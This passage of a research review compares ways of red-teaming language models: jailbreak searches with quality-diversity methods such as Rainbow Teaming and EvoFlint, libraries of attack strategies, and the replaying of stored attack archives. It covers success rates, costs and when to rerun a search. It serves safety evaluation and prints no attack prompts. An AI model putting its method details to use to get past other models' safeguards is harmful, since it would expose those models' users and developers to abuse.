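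The choice of attacker alone can make a large difference. Ma and colleagues gave the same skills to two coding agents and used both to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. One succeeded on 75% of requests and the other on 50%, although with 20 requests each, some of that gap may be chance. The attacker's starting ability also affects how much a strategy seems to help. Zhang and colleagues' skill added 5.6 points for one attacking model and 7.3 for another on the same target. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a library of strategies raised one attacker's success rate from 14% to 52%.

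An evaluator can still compare models by fixing the attacker, the strategies, the requests and the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues make a similar comparison, reporting that OpenAI's trained attacker succeeds up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The evaluator can then pair results by request, but not by prompt, which is how McNemar's test pairs them on a frozen suite. The attacker should also run several times on each model, because it writes different prompts each time. If the attacker is a commercial model and its developer later withdraws it, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Stored prompts avoid that problem, so an evaluator might use strategies to look for failures and a frozen suite to measure change.

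### EvoFlint's archives of conversations

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) combines strategies with quality-diversity search. Its archive has one cell for each of six harm types, and each cell holds several conversation plans. A plan sets out the stages but not the wording, so an attacking model can apply it to many requests. Success rates after the search were 98.7% on GPT-4o, 94.3% on Qwen3-32B, 59.7% on GPT-5.4 and 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

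Qiao and colleagues appear to have evolved a separate archive for each model, though they never say so outright. They describe an archive of 39 strategies "against GPT-4o", and their search stores lessons about how its particular target refuses. If so, each of the four figures measures an archive on the same model it was evolved against. The figures would be strong evidence that strategies carry over if a single archive had produced all four. The paper reports no test of one model's archive on another.

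The study suggests that strategies can be reused across requests to the same model. Qiao and colleagues attribute their method's lead over its rivals to plans that work on many requests, while the rivals start over for each one. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by letting each plan attack only the request it was evolved on.

EvoFlint would also suit a direct comparison of strategies and prompts, since each plan comes with the conversations it produced. Researchers could replay the attacker's stored messages on a second model and also have the attacker follow the same plan there from the beginning, giving both methods the same number of attempts.

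### Does an old archive help a new search?

Rainbow Teaming accepts existing prompts as seeds, but Samvelyan and colleagues began their safety searches with newly written ones. There appears to be no controlled comparison of quality-diversity searches started with and without an old archive, run against the same new model with the same budget. Qiao and colleagues say that without seeds, the first several generations only rediscover well-known attacks, but they report no unseeded run.

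Related experiments give some reason to expect a benefit. Samvelyan and colleagues compared their usual search with one that ignored the archive and wrote every candidate from scratch. In a version that looks for trivia questions a model gets wrong, building on stored questions raised average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and coverage from 90% to 97%, and the questions overlapped less in wording. But the stored questions all came from the same search against the same model, so none could be out of date.

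*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested its search with and without human-designed attacks in the starting library. The search succeeded 78% of the time without them and 82% with them (the paper's text gives 86%). These attacks came from published work rather than from an earlier search.

The closest controlled test comes from Yin and colleagues, although it seeds a trained attacker and not an archive. They trained attackers against GPT-5.6 Luna from three starting points and measured success within ten attempts:

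| Starting point | Success on GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0% |
| Attacker first trained on GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| Attacker first trained on GPT-5 nano | 87.5% |

The untrained attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Extra training alone can't explain the 87.5%, because the attacker from GPT-4o mini also had an earlier round of training. The result depended on whether the attacker could already succeed occasionally on the new model. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring its success there before continuing the training.

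A tester could check an old archive the same way, by replaying it before using it as seeds. However, a quality-diversity search may need these seeds less, because a judge that compares responses can guide the search before any attack succeeds.

The replay is also necessary because the judge might otherwise compare new responses with saved ones from the old model. A stale prompt could then keep its cell because of a response that the new model would never give.

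### Does seeding steer the search towards old failures?

Seeding probably steers a search towards old failures, at least at first, because every early candidate is a rewrite of an old prompt. Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter wouldn't prevent this, since it compares only wording.

Rainbow Teaming's preference for weak cells adds a less obvious bias. A seeded search rarely revisits cells where old prompts still work. This fills the grid efficiently, but the search can miss new weaknesses in those cells, and the finished archive may resemble the old one partly for that reason.

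Ma and colleagues' results fit the idea that old attacks are more useful as material to draw on than as designs to preserve. When their agent had to keep an attack's central idea, its revisions raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% across the 47 attacks. Ten new attacks with no assigned parent averaged 83.2%. The comparison is unfair to the revisions, because the agent had to revise every old attack, however poor. The new attacks weren't made entirely from scratch either, since the agent could consult the existing skills and the records of earlier attempts.

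Even failed attacks can contain useful parts. The researchers rejected one candidate that averaged 36.5%, worse than the stronger of its two parents. A later combination reused part of it and succeeded on every development request and model. A stale archive may also contain useful parts, although nobody has tested this with an archive of prompts.

How much reuse narrows a search also depends on how much the search explores. On Llama 3, successful attacks from Zymet and colleagues' concentrating policy used requests that were much more alike than those from random combinations (an average similarity of 0.27 against 0.15). Successful attacks from the exploring policy had an average request similarity of 0.16, almost the same as for random combinations, and that policy still doubled the success rate.

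A tester who wants to find both old and new weaknesses could split the budget between a seeded search and one that starts with an empty archive. Comparing the strategies and success rates in the two resulting archives would show what the seeded search missed.

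## When is rerunning an old archive worth more than searching again?

Rerunning an old archive takes so little effort that a tester should nearly always do it first. It can replace a new search when the aim is to compare models, or when it exposes so many failures that the developer has to change the model anyway. If it finds few failures, only a new search can show whether the model has become safer or the archive is out of date.

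### The cost of a search and of a replay

Prices depend on the hardware, so Samvelyan and colleagues give the cost of Rainbow Teaming in model calls. Each iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the source model and four to the judge, which makes 14,000 calls over 2,000 iterations. Each call handles a batch of prompts, 16 in most experiments, so the number of separate generations is

7 × 2,000 × 16 = 224,000.

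This figure is approximate. The paper lists a batch size of 32, which would double the figure. But the similarity filter discards about 24% of new prompts before they reach the source model. If those prompts skip the remaining calls, the total falls to about 186,000.

To replay a finished archive, a tester generates four responses to each of the 100 prompts and judges each response once, which takes 800 generations in total. A search takes about 280 times as many generations.

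A typical search took about two days, and the team had access to 128 to 256 A100 GPUs. One search probably needed only part of that cluster, because 224,000 generations in two days is just 1.3 per second. At that speed, replaying the archive would take about ten minutes.

With 16 candidates per iteration, the fresh search makes about 240 tries per cell after filtering, so repeated tries alone could explain its 39% success rate against the fine-tuned Llama 2.

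In the Gemma study, Mitra needed about 4 hours for each search and 8 minutes for each replay, a ratio of 30 to 1. The ratio is smaller than for Rainbow Teaming because Mitra's search tries fewer candidates per cell and doesn't need a language model to write them.

### Failures found per hour

Mitra's times and success rates allow a rough estimate of what each method finds:

| Method | Time | Failures on Gemma 3 | Per hour | Failures on Gemma 4 | Per hour |
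|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 plain prompts | 13 min | 45 | 214 | 18 | 87 |
| Replay of one old archive | 8 min | 11–17 | 85–127 | 4–7 | 26–53 |
| Fresh search | 4 h | 85 | 21 | 31 | 8 |

The estimate assumes that every archive fills 252 cells. The rates reported for individual searches fit either 252 or 216 cells, and with 216 the archive figures would be a seventh lower. The estimate also assumes that plain prompts run at the same speed as replayed ones and that the judge's labels are correct. An audit by a larger judge suggests that only 74% of the fresh searches' harmful labels are right, in which case those searches found about 63 failures on Gemma 3 and 23 on Gemma 4.

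A replay finds several times as many failures per hour as a search, but only for eight minutes. The archive then has no prompts left, and a second pass at temperature 0 would give the same responses. The search continues and ends up finding five to eight times as many failures as the replay on Gemma 3, and four to nine times as many on Gemma 4.

A tester with several old archives can narrow the gap by replaying them all. When Mitra replayed the archives from the other three generations on Gemma 3, any two sources shared only 20% to 35% of the cells where either produced harmful responses. Replaying all nine archives would take 72 minutes and should find clearly more than replaying one.

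Plain prompts find failures even more efficiently, but the failures are less varied. All 45 failures on Gemma 3 come from undisguised requests in at most seven harm types, whereas each of the search's 85 failures is a different combination of strategy, encoding and harm type. The search's total also excludes every successful prompt that a better one replaced in its cell.

A replay can take fewer generations per failure than a fresh search even when it finds almost nothing. On the fine-tuned Llama 2, replaying the 300 held-out prompts found one failure and took 600 generations, counting one response and one judgement per prompt. The fresh search found about 39 failures at roughly 5,700 generations each. The replay was almost ten times as efficient by this measure, but the choice has to depend on what the additional failures are worth.

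### Why a low replay rate is weak evidence

One confirmed harmful response proves that a model can fail, even if the prompt came from a search against another model. A developer can therefore act on a high replay rate without running a new search, though people should first check a sample of the responses.

A model with a low replay rate can have almost any level of vulnerability. In the quality-diversity studies, replay rates were below 7% on models where a fresh search reached 12% (Gemma 4), 34% (Gemma 3), 39% (the fine-tuned Llama 2) and 95% (the original Llama 2, tested with Mistral's archives).

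Suppose a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable. An old archive gets a low rate on 95% of robust models but also on 70% of vulnerable ones, because it is often stale. These numbers are invented, but they show the imbalance:

chance that the model is robust after a low rate = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

chance that the model is vulnerable after a high rate = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

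The low rate has barely moved the tester from 50%, while the high rate has nearly settled the matter.

Even a fresh search can produce a misleadingly low success rate if the tester counts how often single attempts succeed instead of whether the search eventually finds a working attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports both measures. Single attempts rarely succeeded in cybersecurity, influence operations, general harmful content or indirect prompt injection, but a persistent automated search found a working attack in most scenarios. The search failed in more than half of scenarios only for biological and chemical requests. A replay gives each prompt a handful of attempts, so its result is closer to the single-attempt rate than to the result of a persistent search.

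### A decision rule

A tester who has already replayed an archive should search as well if

m × L > c.

Here m is the number of genuine failures the search is expected to add to those already found, L is the average cost of leaving one of them undiscovered, and c is the full cost of the search, including judging and human review. The same rule applies to the replay, with m counting only failures beyond those the plain prompts found. Because the cheap methods come first, the tester can use their results to revise the estimate of m before paying for the expensive one.

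For Gemma 4, suppose the two GPUs that Mitra used cost $5 an hour together and a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each reported failure. The search costs $20 in computing and $310 in review, for a total of $330. If 23 of its 31 reported failures are genuine, and the replay has already found seven of those, the search adds 16. It is worth running if

L > $330 ÷ 16 ≈ $21.

A developer would probably put L, the cost of a missed failure, well above $21 for any widely used product. For requests about biological weapons, L is so large that even a small chance of finding one more failure can justify a search. Skipping the search is easier to justify when the failures would be mild, such as rude language from a chatbot with few users, or when nobody has time to fix the failures a search would find.

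The rule also affects the order of work. If a replay exposes dozens of failures, the developer will have to retrain the model. Searching after retraining gives more useful results for the same money, because an immediate search would test a model that is about to be replaced.

### Judging and human review

Judging uses much of the compute. In Rainbow Teaming, four of the seven calls in each iteration go to the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the search would need much less compute if a model could judge accurately in one call, which by their count would reduce each iteration to four calls.

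Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) report a similar share in dollars for *AutoRISE*, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program that generates attacks and three language models judge every response. Judging took 54% to 72% of their spending on model calls. A cheaper judge would save most of that, but its extra mistakes would go to a human reviewer or, worse, into the archive.

Human review can take longer than the search. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from plain-language instructions. The agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 harmful goals. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, but testing every attack type and harm category would take days.

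Help Net Security argues that the scarce skill is now telling real risks from scoring errors among several hundred automated findings. Its example is a dashboard with 232 critical findings. Checking them at five minutes each would take 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks took.

Replaying an archive takes less review than a new search because it finds fewer failures. Reviewers may also have already checked the archive's prompts, so they can concentrate on the new responses.

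### What recent searches cost

No study from 2025 or 2026 reports the dollar cost of a quality-diversity archive, but several report costs for other automated searches. Those costs vary widely because the methods do different amounts of work.

Gautam and colleagues spent only $41 on a search against four moderately robust models and $75 on another against two harder models. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) spent about $2,400, or $240 per model, attacking ten models through branching conversations. A single search with *AgenticRed* (2026), which evolves whole attack systems, cost between $500 and $1,000 and ran on three GPUs for five days.

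Trained attackers are expensive to build. *Agent Against Agent* estimates that training one by reinforcement learning can take 10,000 queries to the target, which would cost more than $100 on a model such as GPT-5. The resulting attacker often works poorly on other models. The paper's own library of strategies cost about $20 to build, not counting a subscription to a coding agent. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained their attacker with about as much compute as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model.

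An attack library that takes little compute to build can still take a lot to test. *AutoPI* (2026) compares four prompt-injection methods on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B. The library from *Agent Against Agent* took about 2 GPU-hours to build, but the whole test took more than 220. A trained attacker needed at least 141 GPU-hours, 78 of them for training, and *AutoPI*'s own method needed 29. *AutoPI*'s method won its own comparison, and the methods made different numbers of attempts, so the ranking is less certain than the size of the range in GPU-hours.

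### Do searches cost more as models harden?

Searches cost more per success on harder models. Gautam and colleagues recorded 579 successes in the cheaper search and 258 in the more expensive one, which works out to 7 cents and 29 cents each. The true cost for the harder models is higher because a recorded success often doesn't repeat. When the researchers sent the prompts again, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Dividing 29 cents by those rates gives 67 cents to $1 per success that a tester could expect to reproduce.

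Young's results show the increase across more models. Each model was tested on the same 100 requests, and the search on a request ended as soon as it succeeded. The table covers seven of the ten models and includes all calls to the target, attacker and judge.

| Model | Requests that succeeded | Total calls | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 893 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 4,170 | 43 |
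| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 10,325 | 108 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 24,456 | 314 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 73% | 24,301 | 333 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 13,063 | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 8,658 | 206 |

If every call cost the same, these searches would have cost from about $22 to about $600 each. But the hardest model to attack was not the most expensive. The search drops conversation branches that score badly, so it may end sooner on a model that refuses firmly from the start. Early stopping also exaggerates the contrast with weak models. Rainbow Teaming and Mitra's search run for a fixed number of iterations, so a harder model yields fewer failures for the same price.

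The time human attackers need has risen more steeply. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations. The Institute's testers still succeeded against every system they tested.

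Replay doesn't necessarily become a better choice relative to a fresh search when a model is harder to attack, because old prompts also work less often on it. In the Gemma estimates, the number of failures per hour fell by a factor of about 2.7 from Gemma 3 to the more robust Gemma 4 for both the fresh search and the replays, so their relative speed stayed about the same.

Shortening a new search may save more than rerunning an old archive. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that most of the gains on the two gpt-oss models came between 10 and 50 attempts per request, with little benefit after that. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that successes also came early on newer models. The first step of one method that refines its prompts step by step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. The strongest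 attack on Fable 5.1 used no refinement.

Stopping early is risky, however, because a search with diminishing returns from one kind of attack may still find others. Gautam and colleagues' search against the two harder models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, found very little in its first 100 rounds. It then discovered two new kinds of attack, which account for 97% of the prompts that succeeded. Their earlier search against the easier models lasted only 36 rounds. A tester who stopped the second search at that point would have thought the harder models almost immune to it.

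### Applying the rule

#### A minor update

After a minor update, most old failures are likely to remain, as 0DIN found with its catalogue of attacks on two versions of Claude Opus. A replay is then both cheap and productive, and a developer can run it on every release and search only on some of them. With Mitra's times, searching on every tenth release would bring the average down to

8 minutes + (240 ÷ 10) minutes = 32 minutes per release,

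compared with four hours for searching every time. The price of this saving is delay. A new weakness that the archive can't detect would survive for about five releases on average before the next search. The developer should search sooner if an update changes the safety training or gives the model new tools, since both make it more likely that m is large.

#### A new model generation

For a new generation, the developer should plan from the start to run a search, even if the replay rate is good, because the new model can have weaknesses that no earlier model had. On Gemma 4, the replay would have found at most seven failures, while the search found 31. The replay is still useful because it adds only 3% to the time, can catch old failures that have returned, and produces results that can help seed the search.

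#### A model trained on the archive

When the developer has trained the model on the archive, the tester can predict a low replay rate, so the result should hardly change the estimate of m. The money set aside for finding failures should go to a fresh search instead.

#### A comparison of many models

Reusing an archive saves the most when it is run on many models. Testing N models separately takes N searches, while sharing an archive takes one search and N replays. At Mitra's speeds, testing 20 models would take 80 hours with separate searches and 6.7 hours with a shared archive. Gautam and colleagues report that running their frozen set of 200 prompts on one more model costs $1 to $3, whereas their search against the two harder models cost about $37 per model. *Jailbreak Distillation* gives the same reason for building a suite once.

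Even an archive built from models outside the comparison will miss weaknesses specific to one of the 20 models. A buyer might therefore use the archive to narrow the 20 models to three, then pay for a search against each of those.

Overall success rates can be reliable even if individual prompts give different results from one run to the next. When Gautam and colleagues replayed prompts on GPT-5.4, most failed to repeat their success, but the success rate for the whole set varied by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points between runs.

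#### When keeping an archive isn't worth it

Someone has to maintain a stored archive by controlling access to it, removing faulty prompts, rescoring old results when a judge changes and replacing prompts that no longer distinguish between models. If this takes two working days a year at the same $60 an hour, it costs $960, which would pay for the computing in 48 searches like Mitra's. A developer with one small model and two releases a year might do better to search each time than to maintain an archive. If each search costs between $500 and $1,000, as with *AgenticRed*, avoiding one or two searches a year covers the maintenance.

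Developers who do keep an archive can enlarge it with little extra compute. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that saving the many earlier versions of the archive that a search produces could increase the number of prompts about tenfold. Replaying all of these prompts would take about 8,000 generations, still under 4% of what a new search requires.
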